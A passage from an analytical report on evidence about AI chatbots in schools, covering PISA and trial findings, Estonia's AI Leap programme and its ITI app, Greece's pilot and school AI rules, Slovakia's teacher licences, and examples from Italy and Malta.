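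In PISA, about six in ten students in OECD countries said they had been asked in lessons to assess the quality of AI-generated information, the OECD reports. The share ranged from 31% to more than 80% across countries. Students who had these lessons and used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than non-users and infrequent users. This is probably the PISA finding that best fits OpenAI's case, and both Schleicher and the OECD's summary of the results mention it.

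According to a footnote, the OECD no longer found a link, on average, between lessons in judging AI output and science scores after it adjusted for the backgrounds of students and schools. This considerably weakens the finding. Better-off students are more likely to get these lessons and also score higher, so their backgrounds may explain the original link. The OECD did find a link between higher scores and tasks in judging online information of any kind. It suggests one possible explanation, that students need general critical reading skills before they can judge AI output well. If so, a school with one spare hour a week might do better to use it for checking sources of every kind than for AI alone.

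The absence of a link doesn't show that the lessons are useless. "Assessing AI-generated information" could mean a term of careful work or a five-minute look at a chatbot's mistakes, and nearly half of the students who did it said they did it only sometimes. A lesson on spotting invented quotations might also succeed without raising science scores.

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria comes closer to testing a teacher's guidance. De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which interested secondary students could join an after-school programme where teachers led sessions with a GPT-4 chatbot. Scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test and by 0.23 on the English part. The English result is more useful because familiarity with the tool wouldn't explain it.

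The gain of 0.23 standard deviations is slightly larger than the PISA gap, and in the opposite direction. But students who weren't chosen went without the teacher and the extra hours of English as well as the chatbot, so the trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Six weeks of after-school English with a good teacher and no computers might also have helped. This is still the most encouraging of these trials for OpenAI, because students with a teacher and a chatbot did better than their comparison group, whereas students with the tutor in the Turkish trial only matched theirs.

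University experiments can have the same problem. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, by rojasc, describes an economics instructor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who taught two sections of one course with the same assignments and exams. One section was allowed to use AI, with structured training and a requirement to disclose its use, and the other was not. This is a sensible way to test whether AI with guidance beats no AI, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of access, because no section had AI without training.

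To isolate the teacher's contribution, researchers would have to give every student the same chatbot but teach only some classes how to use it. The trials in Turkey, Milan and Nigeria didn't make that comparison. OpenAI's proposal to combine access with guidance therefore relies on an assumption these trials didn't test, that a teacher can get students to use a general-purpose chatbot the way the Turkish tutor forced them to use it. It's plausible that good teachers can, but also that most students would still ask the chatbot for the answer.

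Teachers would need training as well. The European Commission cites a 2024 OECD survey in which only 29.7% of teachers in the EU had taken part in professional development on AI for teaching and learning. A trial with specially trained volunteers could easily overstate what a national programme would achieve with other teachers.

### How much good evidence there is

The European Commission's review, *Friend or foe?*, concludes from experimental studies that students who engage constructively with generative AI tend to learn more, while those who take its answers at face value tend to learn less. The Commission adds that PISA 2025 has confirmed this.

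"Confirmed" is too strong, because PISA didn't assign students to use AI well or badly, and the OECD itself says its data don't establish cause. A similar problem can affect experiments. If researchers randomly give some students a chatbot and then compare the thoughtful users with the careless ones, that comparison isn't random, because the students chose how to use the chatbot. The thoughtful students might have learned more from a textbook too. The Turkish trial avoids this problem because Bastani and colleagues, not the students, decided who got hints.

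The Commission recognises that the evidence is thin and calls for large, representative studies that follow students in European schools over time. The experiments with clear results are mostly short. The Bocconi experiment took about 45 minutes, students in the Turkish one sat exams at the end of each session, and the Nigerian programme lasted six weeks. The harm from habitually handing work over to AI, or the benefit from habitually asking it for hints, might take a year to become noticeable.

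There is also little evidence on which students benefit, as Fesler and colleagues noted in their Stanford review. PISA found that better-off students get more lessons in judging AI output, so even an effective guidance programme could widen the gap between rich and poor students if it reaches better-off schools first.

Schleicher compares the situation with medicine, where few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine without rigorous trials. The comparison best fits a ministry about to buy accounts for a whole country, which can choose who gets them first.

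Such a trial would have to be large, but not impossibly so. Suppose a ministry wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the PISA gap, at the usual 5% significance level. If students' results were independent of each other, it would need about 390 students in each group. But students in the same class often have similar attainment. With 25 students per class and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the ministry would need about 2,300 students, or 91 classes, in each group. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many. Adjusting for students' earlier test scores would reduce these numbers, often substantially.

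## Estonia's first year of a national AI programme in schools

AI Leap, the Estonian national programme that OpenAI uses as its main case study, began giving upper secondary teachers AI tools and training in August 2025. Students got a specially adapted chatbot about five months later. Estonia is running a randomised trial with more than 9,000 students, but it brought AI into schools before the results were in. After a year, there is plenty of data on who uses AI and what they think of it, but none yet on whether students learn more.

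### Why Estonia acted

Estonian students took up AI before many of their teachers did. In one study, 90% of upper secondary students had used it for learning in early 2024. Ten months later, 47% of teachers in the study had never used it in their work. Piret Oppi, who manages the AI Leap programme, cites both figures in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in Õpetajate Leht, Estonia's teachers' newspaper.

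Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, describes the worries behind the programme. Companies design commercial chatbots to produce polished answers quickly, so students can hand in those answers without doing the work. Students with strong learning skills might also use AI to get further ahead, while weaker students might rely on it and fall behind. Apolitical adds that a ban wasn't credible because so many students already used AI.

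Estonia's leaders also had economic hopes. President Alar Karis, who initiated the programme, said it would "help Estonia become the world's smartest nation" in the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. The name AI Leap recalls Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into every Estonian school in the 1990s. e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025* is unusually frank about the exchange with technology companies, offering the country as "a sort of testbed" for new learning applications in return for better skills and software. That exchange could be good for students, provided that someone measures the effects on them and can stop the testing if it goes badly.

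The foundation's director, Ivo Visak (2025), described the more modest aim of helping young people manage themselves in an age of AI by giving them equal access to the best tools and teaching them to use those tools sensibly.

### Who pays, who takes part and who supplies the software

A foundation called TI-Hüpe, the Estonian name for AI Leap, has run the programme since spring 2025, according to its *For Whom and When?*. The education ministry pays half the costs, and private partners, including the telecoms company Telia, pay the rest. Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*, from the EU's information network on education systems, says the founders of Skype and Wise helped start the programme. Apolitical puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, or about €160 for each of roughly 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. That figure probably excludes the many hours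 teachers spend learning to use AI.

*TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026) reports that 154 of Estonia's 156 upper secondary schools joined the programme. The pilot covered grades 10 and 11. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak said the foundation started with these schools because their flexible curriculum lets it test and change things faster.

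OpenAI supplies ChatGPT accounts for teachers and worked with University of Tartu researchers on the students' app. Teachers also get Gemini, Google's chatbot. Having two suppliers should make it easier for the foundation to leave one of them. The Institute of the Estonian Language tests how safe different models are and how well they handle the Estonian language and culture, which helps the foundation choose between suppliers.

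Students had to wait for access partly because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons. Estonia changed the law in December 2025, and students got access in late January. By May, many of them weren't using their accounts.

| ChatGPT accounts, May 2026 | Students | Teachers | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 5,174 | |
| Opened one | 12,417 (63%) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
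| Used it that month, as a share of those who opened one | 5,705 (46%) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |

AI Leap missed all four of these targets. That month, 29% of invited students and 41% of invited teachers used their ChatGPT accounts. Others may have used AI outside these accounts, since teachers also had Gemini and students could use the ordinary ChatGPT. Apolitical says the programme isn't trying to increase use for its own sake, which is somewhat at odds with a target for monthly users.

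Apolitical gives a much higher figure for teachers, 3,523 weekly users in March. Gemini may explain the difference, but Apolitical may also have mistaken activated accounts for weekly users. The figure is about 72% of 4,900 teachers, and Apolitical says 71% had activated their accounts by then.

### How AI Leap supports teachers

Each school's principal leads the programme there and is responsible for getting teachers involved, Euronews reported. Nine regional managers across seven regions, or about one for every 17 schools, coordinate seminars and meetings between schools.

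The foundation opened the pilot year with a two-day training event in August 2025. Visak also planned regional meetings for school leaders and seminars on method for the teachers who would run "learning circles" in their own schools. Apolitical reports that 90% of school leaders had attended some training by December.

In a learning circle, teachers from one school meet to work out how to use AI and compare what happens in their classrooms. A history teacher might bring an essay question that a chatbot can answer in seconds. Her colleagues could help her redesign it so that students have to defend their choice of sources in class, and she could report back a month later. This takes longer than a lecture on writing prompts, but it addresses the homework she sets. The foundation also provides subject-specific materials and an online community where teachers can share them.

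Visak reports that 67% of schools had active learning communities, so about 50 schools didn't have one after a year of national support. These communities succeed when school management backs them, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). A principal can support them by putting their meetings in the timetable.

Oppi argues that schools can't change unless teachers learn together, and that teachers need time and a safe place to experiment. Early in the programme, one teacher told the newspaper Eesti Elu that teaching more than thirty lessons a week left little time for research. The teacher wanted to consult experts in the subject, and took the message behind the learning circles to be "you do it". This is a reasonable complaint, since a group of beginners can share what they have tried but may not be able to tell whether it worked.

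### What the teacher survey found

In AI Leap's spring survey, 794 of 828 teachers (96%) had used AI at work, and 723 estimated that it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. These figures come from the programme's first-year report, which Park summarises in *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*. Oppi gives the survey total as nearly 800 teachers and Visak as 880, perhaps because they counted incomplete questionnaires differently. All three accounts put the share using AI above 90%.

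The foundation invited 5,174 teachers to open ChatGPT accounts. If it sent the survey to the same teachers, the 828 respondents are about 16% of them. Teachers who use AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it than those who don't, so the 96% is probably too high. But this self-selection would have to be strong to make a large difference. If only 80% of all teachers used AI, users would have to be nearly six times as likely to respond as non-users to produce 794 users and 34 non-users. Most teachers in these schools probably do use AI, at least occasionally.

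The 1.8-hour average is less reliable because nobody timed the teachers. They had to guess how long a worksheet, for example, would have taken without AI, and they may more easily remember one that took two minutes than one they had to rewrite. The average also leaves out 105 respondents who gave no estimate. If none of them saved any time, the average for all 828 falls to about 1.6 hours.

Teachers may not have subtracted the time they spent learning to use the tools either. For example, a teacher who saves 1.8 hours a week on preparation but attends an hour-long learning circle every two weeks has a net saving of 1.3 hours a week. The foundation could get a better figure by asking teachers to keep time diaries and giving a randomly chosen group their accounts a term later. This would be easiest in the schools it is only now reaching.

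AI Leap also asked how teachers had changed their work. In autumn 2025, 1,117 teachers answered, and in spring, 880.

| What teachers had done | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed homework because of AI | 66% | 71% |
| Directed students to use AI applications | 64% | 68% |
| Changed how they give feedback | 43% | 48% |
| Changed their assessment system | 29% | 31% |

The increases are small, and some may not be real, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 4 points in random samples of this size. The differences between the rows are more informative, with most teachers having changed their homework but fewer than a third having changed how they assess students. Oppi argues that a correct answer no longer proves that a student understood the problem, and that teachers need to see the questions, reasoning and corrections that led to it. If so,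 assessment is the practice that most needs to change, and teachers have so far changed it least.

### ITI, the chatbot that asks questions first

The students' app, ITI, uses ChatGPT's technology but is meant to make students think about what they are doing before they get help. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while ITI first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is pressed for time.

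Estonian educational psychologists developed 19 criteria for how the app should behave, and the developers continuously test it against them. The criteria include whether the app helps a student plan, prompts her to find her own mistakes and asks her to explain her reasoning. An app that passes these tests behaves like a good tutor, but students may not learn as much from it as they would from one.

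ITI keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. OpenAI can't use students' conversations to train its models. The app can direct students to Estonian support services if a chat contains warning signs.

About 900 students tried the app in late 2025, and Apolitical reports that they liked getting questions instead of answers. But the 182 students who responded to AI Leap's own survey in spring 2026 gave ITI an average of 3.07 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, against a target of 4.2. They gave it 3.21 for helping them learn better and 3.32 for answers that were easy to follow. Its net promoter score was −27.5, and the foundation had wanted a score above zero.

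Companies use the net promoter score to measure whether customers would recommend a product. Respondents choose a number from 0 to 10. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, 7 or 8 passives, and 6 or below detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it can range from −100 to 100. Visak reports that 20% of the students were promoters, which means about 47.5% were detractors and the remaining 32.5% were passives.

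The scale is harsh because a rating of 6 out of 10 counts against the app as much as a 0, so if every student chose 6, the score would be −100. The satisfaction rating of 3.07, close to the middle of a scale from 1 to 5, suggests that students were lukewarm rather than hostile.

For a random sample of 182, the margin of error on this net promoter score is about 11 points, so the true score would probably lie between −39 and −16. That is precise enough to conclude that ITI missed its target. The sample is far too small to compare schools, because the 182 students were spread over 154 of them. The respondents also make up only 1.5% of the students who had opened accounts, and they may not be typical, since annoyed students or fans of the app might have been keener to respond.

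The comments help explain the ratings. One student compared the app to an assistant teacher and liked that it did not give away answers. Others complained that it asked too many questions, that its use of Estonian was confusing when they were learning a foreign language, or that ordinary ChatGPT was better.

Some of these students may be complaining about effort that the app was designed to require. People often dislike effort that is good for them, so a low rating doesn't show that ITI teaches badly. But ITI shares a weakness with Study Mode, because students who find it tiresome can switch to ordinary ChatGPT, and then the 19 criteria don't help them.

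The foundation plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible in 2026/27. This would be an improvement if ITI stopped questioning students who have already shown they understand. If it simply gave answers sooner, satisfaction would probably rise, but the app would lose its purpose. Because either change could raise the ratings, the foundation would need to test students without AI to know which had happened.

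### Differences between schools

Helis Luks, a politics student at the University of Tartu and an intern at AI Leap, visited five upper secondary schools between February and April 2026. She interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers and reported her findings in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). She was most surprised by how much the schools differed. In some, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password. Most schools had no clear position on when and how to use AI, and often left the decision to individual teachers. The schools that were furthest ahead had leaders who had made AI a priority early.

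Some students used ITI much more than others, mainly because their schools had told them more about it. Those who used it said it explained things well and made them think, but they also found some of its guiding questions too simple and noticed made-up information in its responses. Some liked that it withheld answers, while others found this irritating.

Luks heard a lot of unease about AI in general. Some students feared that using it would make them stupid or make them look unable to cope alone. The largest group of students cared mostly about results and trusted AI's answers, but checked them. She was more worried about students who used it superficially, because they might not develop learning skills or recognise false information. Teachers were much more sceptical than students and used AI mainly to prepare lessons. Some were adapting their teaching, while others tried to keep AI out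 of the classroom.

Thirty-three interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. They covered five schools, about 3% of those in the programme, and four or five students can't represent a whole school. Luks also worked for the organisation she was writing about, though she says she began out of distrust of AI and her account is hardly flattering to the programme.

Nearly every school joined AI Leap, but her findings suggest that participation alone doesn't give students equal access. A student whose teachers can't set up an account doesn't have the same access as one whose principal has been planning for AI for two years. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026) makes a related point, that income, place of residence and school resources all affect people's opportunities to use AI. Free accounts help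 with income differences, but schools still need teachers who have time to explain the app.

### The University of Tartu's risk assessment

AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme's risks. Margit Sutrop, a professor of practical philosophy, and Katrin Laas-Mikko, a specialist in AI ethics, led the work from January to June 2026. Their team included experts in computer security, law and media studies.

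TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* identifies 12 risks in three areas. The team studied the app and the programme's documents and interviewed key people involved. They assessed each risk's possible causes and consequences and its effect on educational goals and ethical values. They also described the existing safeguards for each risk, suggested more, and named who should be responsible for them.

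| Area | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Education | The programme doesn't support Estonia's educational goals well enough |
| Education | Assessment becomes less reliable and cheating more normal |
| Education | Teachers lose their leading role, and their relationships with students weaken |
| Education | Teachers feel overworked and tired of change |
| Education | Schools can't meet their legal duties or protect students' and teachers' rights |
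| Society | The app doesn't reflect Estonia's language, curriculum and culture |
| Society | A foreign supplier's app passes on values that conflict with Estonia's |
| Society | Students treat AI as a person and withdraw from other people |
| Technology and governance | Outsiders get hold of students' or teachers' data, or someone misuses it |
| Technology and governance | A supplier raises its prices and strains the state budget |
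| Technology and governance | A service fails and disrupts teaching |
| Technology and governance | An app built in Estonia is worse or less secure than a foreign one |

Estonia could protect itself from foreign price rises and foreign values by building its own app, but that app might be worse than the foreign ones. The foundation can reduce this problem, though not solve it, for example by keeping its 19 criteria and teaching materials separate from any one company's model so that it can switch suppliers.

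The risk of overwork also matters when interpreting the teacher survey, because teachers can save 1.8 hours on preparation and still feel more tired if they spend those hours redesigning homework and worrying about who wrote it.

The team recommended that Estonia judge the app by whether it supports deep learning, students' all-round development and teachers' professionalism. *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), an AI Leap press release published in Õpetajate Leht, adds that Estonia should regularly assess the programme's effects on learning, teachers' work, equality, and the Estonian language and culture. Monthly user counts and net promoter scores don't measure any of these.

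AI Leap calls the analysis independent, although it commissioned the work. The list doesn't look softened, since it includes the possibility that the programme will fail at its main purpose. The timing is a bigger weakness, because the team began on 22 January, just as students were about to get the app, and finished at the end of the school year. The analysis could help the foundation improve the second year, but it came too late to influence whether the first went ahead.

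### What the trial will measure

Apolitical reports that the University of Tartu is running the trial with Stanford and OpenAI, using standardised tests and records of students' chats. The researchers are also tracking motivation, persistence, learning strategies and students' ability to manage their own learning. These are sensible measures, because an app that asks questions might teach habits that take longer to appear in test scores.

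Apolitical expected findings in 2026. Visak's timetable puts interim results in the 2026/27 school year and results on impact in 2027/28. The two accounts agree if Apolitical meant the interim results.

AI Leap offered the app to nearly every school at once, so it is hard to find a comparison group. Researchers could still randomly assign classes to different versions of the app, or ask randomly chosen teachers to build lessons around it while others carry on as before. The second design would come close to testing what a teacher's guidance adds, which the trials in Turkey, Milan and Nigeria didn't test.

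The trial would also need many students. Suppose the extra lessons raised the share who use the app from 30% to 60%, and the app improved each user's score by 0.2 standard deviations. The average difference between the groups would be only 0.06 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.2), because the lessons wouldn't change whether most students used the app. Detecting that difference would take about 4,300 students per group, and more after allowing for the similarity of classmates' results. A trial of 9,000 would therefore probably be too small unless the researchers could also adjust for earlier test scores.

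Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial chatbots for schoolwork, according to Apolitical, so students who don't use ITI will often be using ordinary ChatGPT. If ITI users do better, it may be only because ITI is less harmful than ordinary ChatGPT, as the tutor in the Turkish trial was less harmful than the plain chatbot.

### Expanding before the results

Meanwhile, Visak's plan for 2026/27 adds 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers to AI Leap, in new tenth-grade classes and vocational schools. It also offers AI tools and training to up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which run through ninth grade.

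Visak told Õpetajate Leht that vocational schools joined a year late partly because the foundation was cautious about its capacity and partly because those schools had only recently moved to four-year courses with more general subjects. Anneli Entson, who heads a vocational centre in Pärnu, said her teachers already used AI, but unevenly. She hoped AI Leap would make their use more consistent, but warned that teachers mustn't feel forced into it.

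Basic-school pupils don't get ITI yet. Training their teachers first seems right, although some people think the wait is too hesitant and Visak accepts that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale. If the trial finds that the app does harm, Estonia will have trained some teachers unnecessarily, which is a much less serious mistake than giving the app to every 12-year-old. The expansion to vocational students is harder to defend on those grounds, but delaying it would have left them with commercial chatbots and less help from their teachers.

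### Whether other countries could copy Estonia

Emanuele Bardone, a researcher at the University of Tartu, thinks other countries might not find AI Leap easy to copy, and discussed why in Education Technology Society's October 2026 podcast episode, *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?* The subtitle of an academic article he wrote with Forsler describes AI Leap as "navigating uncertainty through the production of education futures". In other words, a government that doesn't know what AI will do to schools can still act by offering a convincing picture of their future. Estonia already had such a picture in Tiger Leap, an earlier school technology project that many parents and teachers would remember. A country whose last big project of this kind failed would have a harder time persuading parents and teachers.

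Estonia is also small. Germany has about 60 times as many people, so a programme of the same size per person would cost around €240 million for its pilot year and need 540 regional managers. Getting agreement might be harder than finding the money, because each of Germany's 16 states runs its own schools. Estonia could change one law in December and give students the app in January. It also had technology entrepreneurs willing to help start and pay for a public programme, which a ministry can't order people to do.

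Other countries could still borrow parts of Estonia's programme, such as training teachers before students get access and starting a trial in the first year, since neither depends on a country's size. A large country could improve on the design by starting in one region and keeping another as a comparison. AI Leap plans to offer other governments a model in 2027/28, the same year it expects to publish the trial's results.

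## Greece, Slovakia, Italy and Malta: school rules, teacher support and AI courses

OpenAI uses four other European countries to illustrate its advice to governments. It cites Greece for national rules on AI in secondary schools, Slovakia for a partnership with a local IT company, Malta for teaching AI literacy as well as providing access to AI, and Italy for the research at Bocconi. Greece and Slovakia are the most useful for judging that advice, because their programmes involve schoolteachers.

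### The Greek pilot

On 5 September 2025, the Greek government signed a memorandum with OpenAI, the Onassis Foundation (a Greek charity) and Endeavor Greece, which supports entrepreneurs. The agreement brought ChatGPT Edu into a small number of secondary schools. According to Parapolitika, the Onassis Foundation plans and pays for the pilot, and an organisation called The Tipping Point in Education trains the participants.

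*Χρήση εργαλείων τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στη δημόσια δευτεροβάθμια εκπαίδευση* (2026), a parliamentary question from the centre-left opposition party PASOK, gives the most detailed timetable. Teachers were to train in October and November 2025 and use the tool from December to February. Students would start between March and June 2026, using it for assignments and projects under a teacher's supervision. Everyone in the participating schools would use it fully in 2026–27. This gave teachers a head start of about five months, the same as in Estonia.

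By July 2026 the pilot had reached 20 schools in ten regions, with about 400 teachers and more than 2,000 students. *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026), an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports these figures from a conference speech by OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon. He said early data showed high rates of acceptance and use. Both are measures of adoption, and the article gives no numbers for either.

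Politis describes the schools as gymnasia, for students aged about 12 to 15. The Onassis Foundation says they are lykeia, for students aged about 15 to 18, and Euronews also described the pilot as upper secondary when Greece announced it. The foundation is probably right, since it runs the project.

OpenAI wrote that the schools were chosen to reflect regional and socio-economic diversity. The 20 schools are well spread across ten regions, but according to the Onassis Foundation, six are Onassis Public High Schools and the others are selected "model" and "experimental" schools. Greek model schools admit students by entrance exam, so their students are likely to be stronger than average and may be better at noticing when a chatbot is wrong.

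The Onassis schools have a different problem, because they only began operating as Onassis schools in the year the pilot started. If their students improve, the cause could be the new school, ChatGPT, or both. A minister deciding whether to extend the pilot to an ordinary school on an island would learn fairly little from either group.

### What the Greek rules require

In May 2026, Greece's education and digital governance ministries issued a joint decision on AI in schools. According to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, it covers classroom and distance learning in every public secondary school. Orthodoxia News Agency's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία* (2026) carries the ministry's announcement of the main rules.

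| Part of school life | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Taking part | Voluntary for students and teachers, with no effect on how anyone assesses them |
| Supervision | A teacher supervises all use |
| Exams and tests | No AI, unless the teacher has explicitly planned a controlled use |
| Assignments | AI may not produce all or a significant part of the work |
| Marking | No fully automated assessment of students or teachers |
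| Personal data | No profiling, and no entering of names, photographs, voice samples, marks or health data |
| New systems | A data protection impact assessment before any use |
| Staff | An AI coordinator in every school |
| Information | At least one event a year for students and parents |

The decision also bans deepfakes made without consent, invented references and the unauthorised use of AI applications.

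EU privacy law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts handling data in a risky way. The organisation has to write down what it will collect and why, what could go wrong, and how it will reduce the danger. For a school chatbot, that means working out who can read a 16-year-old's conversations and how long the supplier keeps them. Both are much easier to change before students start using the chatbot.

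Some of the rules are clear enough for teachers to apply without help. For example, they can't let software mark essays on its own or paste in a list of names and marks to get comments for school reports. Other rules will cause arguments. Students are supposed to be able to use ChatGPT Edu to learn foreign languages, but the ban on voice samples, read literally, rules out speaking practice because it involves recording a student's voice.

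The rule on assignments is even harder to apply, because what counts as a significant part of the work depends on the purpose of the exercise. No national rule can define that for every assignment, so teachers will have to explain it each time, and they often won't be able to tell whether a student complied.

A more basic limit of supervision is that teachers can watch students use ChatGPT Edu in lessons, but cannot watch them use whatever chatbot they like at home. ThinkYoung's 79% figure is about homework and assignments, so the strictest part of the Greek framework covers the setting where unguided use was already least likely. Only the assignment rule applies at home, and it relies on students' honesty.

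The rules still help because teachers can cite them. A student who asks whether AI is allowed in a test can now get the same answer in Athens and Crete. But more schools can adopt rules without getting practical guidance, and one event a year for students and parents won't provide much.

Most of the practical guidance will therefore have to come from teachers. The Institute of Educational Policy, the state body that advises the education ministry, must approve their training, which covers how AI works, bias, data protection, writing prompts and handling incidents. The ministry's announcement mentions incident handling only as a training topic and gives no procedure for cases such as a student pasting a classmate's medical details into a chatbot. The obvious person to tell is the AI coordinator, a teacher at the school. The coordinator also has to check that people use the tools properly,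 organise who takes part, and answer questions about safety and data, but the announcement doesn't mention any reduction in teaching hours.

Greece has also trained teachers outside the pilot. Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στην τάξη* (2026) reports that 1,044 teachers from across the country completed a programme run by The Tipping Point and the Institute of Educational Policy, with support from Piraeus Bank. That is over twice as many as in the pilot, but the figure doesn't show what these teachers do differently in class.

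### Objections in Greece

Critics mainly complain that the government acted before explaining its decision. On 30 March 2026, 22 civil society organisations and experts sent the education minister an open letter, described in *22 Civil Society Organizations & Experts Raise Questions About OpenAI's Entry* (2026) by Homo Digitalis, a digital rights group. The group says the ministry signed the memorandum without openly consulting teachers, students or parents, and then ignored the group's formal request for documents. The signatories asked how the ministry had picked the schools, what data the system collects, which companies handle it, and whether the ministry had considered open-source software, which outsiders can inspect.

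Two PASOK members of parliament, George Papandreou and Stefanos Parastatidis, followed with a question on 7 April. They asked whether anyone had completed a data protection impact assessment before minors used the tool, and requested a copy. They pointed out that the ministry's website had no detailed announcement about joining Education for Countries, while OpenAI's website quoted the minister praising the pilot. A separate question in the Hellenic Parliament a few days earlier raised the danger that schools would depend on private technology companies.

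The dates support the critics. The government published its decision on 12 May, about two months after the student stage was due to begin. If the pilot kept to its timetable, students were using ChatGPT Edu before Greece had national rules for it. Estonia changed its law in December, before giving students access in January.

A reasonable defence of starting before writing the rules is that a ministry will probably write better homework rules after watching 20 schools for a few months than it would by guessing. This defence doesn't work for privacy, because a school can change its homework policy next term but can't easily take back what students have already typed into a company's system.

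The May decision addresses several of the objections by making the impact assessment compulsory, banning profiling and giving parents a contact at the school for questions. It doesn't explain why the government chose OpenAI or how it selected the 20 schools, and those questions matter more as the programme grows. Schools that follow all the rules can still depend on decisions OpenAI makes in the United States. In *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?*, Fotopoulou places the choice of an American supplier in the context of a "New Cold War" over technology.

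### Slovakia starts with the teachers

Slovakia has so far focused on adults. When education minister Tomáš Drucker presented the country's AI plan in Paris in 2025, he said that 70% of Slovak pupils used AI for school tasks while only a quarter of teachers used it in lessons, according to STVR's *Slovakia Launches National Plan for Responsible Use of AI in Schools*. These figures suggest that many pupils were using a tool their teachers had little experience with, but the difference between them doesn't measure a guidance gap because they describe different groups.

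The plan runs from 2025 to 2027. According to the Slovak Ministry of Education's *Integration of AI into Slovak Education* (2026), it includes a €5.8 million national project on AI in education, €15 million for AI competence centres, and a framework for monitoring progress against measurable objectives.

In January 2026 the Slovak Ministry of Education bought 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for about €1.57 million, according to TASR's *Education Ministry Buys 20,000 ChatGPT-Edu Licences For Teachers*. STVR's *Slovakia Invests in AI Education for Future Teachers* reports that trainee teachers and their lecturers got the licences free, and that OpenAI can't use their data to train its models. The ministry says the licences are for 2026, so they cost about €78.50 per person for the year.

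Starting with student teachers takes patience. A student in her final year could be using what she learned with her own pupils within months, but a first-year student won't have her own class for several years, and ChatGPT will have changed a great deal by then. The habit of deciding which parts of an exercise pupils must do themselves should last.

The ministry acted sooner, extending ChatGPT Edu to about 80,000 primary and secondary school teachers within months, according to TASR's *Drucker*. At January's price, 80,000 licences would cost about €6.3 million a year, more than the total cost of the national project on AI in education. Slovakia may well have negotiated a better deal, but the comparison shows why a ministry should budget for training before it buys software for everyone.

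The local partner in OpenAI's Slovak example is the IT company Aricoma. Such a company could be useful because a teacher who can't log in needs help in Slovak before her next lesson. However, the Slovak Ministry of Education credits the expansion to schools to "OpenAI and other partners" without mentioning Aricoma. There is therefore no basis for crediting the company with any particular result, so Slovakia isn't yet much of a test of local support.

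Slovakia has taken a softer approach to school rules than Greece. The Slovak AI Association and a nonprofit called EDULAB wrote an ethical code for schools, and head teachers reviewed it. Like the Greek decision, it bans automated grading and deepfakes and warns schools against entering pupils' personal data. It also sets age limits. STVR's *Slovakia Issues First AI Guidelines for Schools* reports that the ministry plans to recommend the code, whereas the Greek rules are a ministerial decision published in the government gazette. A recommended code is easier to update, and the association and EDULAB intend to do so regularly. But head teachers can presumably ignore it, which could leave pupils in neighbouring towns with different rules.

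The ministry calls its pilot with the teacher-training faculties a success. It says the pilot showed that systematic work with AI can significantly strengthen future teachers' digital skills, but it cites no test results or comparison group. The ministry could easily have checked this by giving half the faculties their licences a term later, then asking student teachers in both halves to find the mistakes in a lesson plan written by a chatbot.

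Better evidence may come from two technical universities, in Bratislava and Košice, which will work with OpenAI's support to study how AI tools affect their students' academic outcomes. The study will need to include tests without AI. It also covers university students, while the ministry's largest group of new users is schoolteachers, so even a very good study wouldn't show whether those teachers are using their accounts well.

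### Italy's evidence comes from a university

OpenAI gives Italy as an example of a partner country in its announcement of the guidance gap. The most informative Italian evidence about students comes from the Bocconi trial of ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning.

That makes Italy an example of a research method more than of a school policy, but the method is worth copying. Asirvatham and colleagues needed only 13 classes and one short session for a fair comparison of students with and without ChatGPT. An education ministry could do the same with 15-year-olds, using more classes and adding a test without AI a month later. In Italy, the ministry would also have to choose regions carefully, because teachers in some have far more AI training than in others.

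### Malta's course for the general public

Malta's AIforAll is a course for the general public, and that makes it weak evidence about teenagers in school, however well it works.

A 45-year-old accountant who learns in a course that chatbots produce false figures will check the next tax rate one gives her. She can also tell when a number looks wrong because she has known the subject for twenty years. A 14-year-old can remember the same lesson perfectly, but he doesn't know enough history to notice a false date. Unlike her, he also has a reason to misuse the tool, because he has homework due the next day. Adults who sign up for a course are probably also keener than average, while a school has to teach every student.

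If a programme gives access only to people who finish a course, some will click through it as fast as they can, and the number of completions would mostly measure how attractive the reward is. A short test before the course and another a few months after it would be far more informative, particularly if people had to catch a chatbot's errors and not just recall that it makes them.

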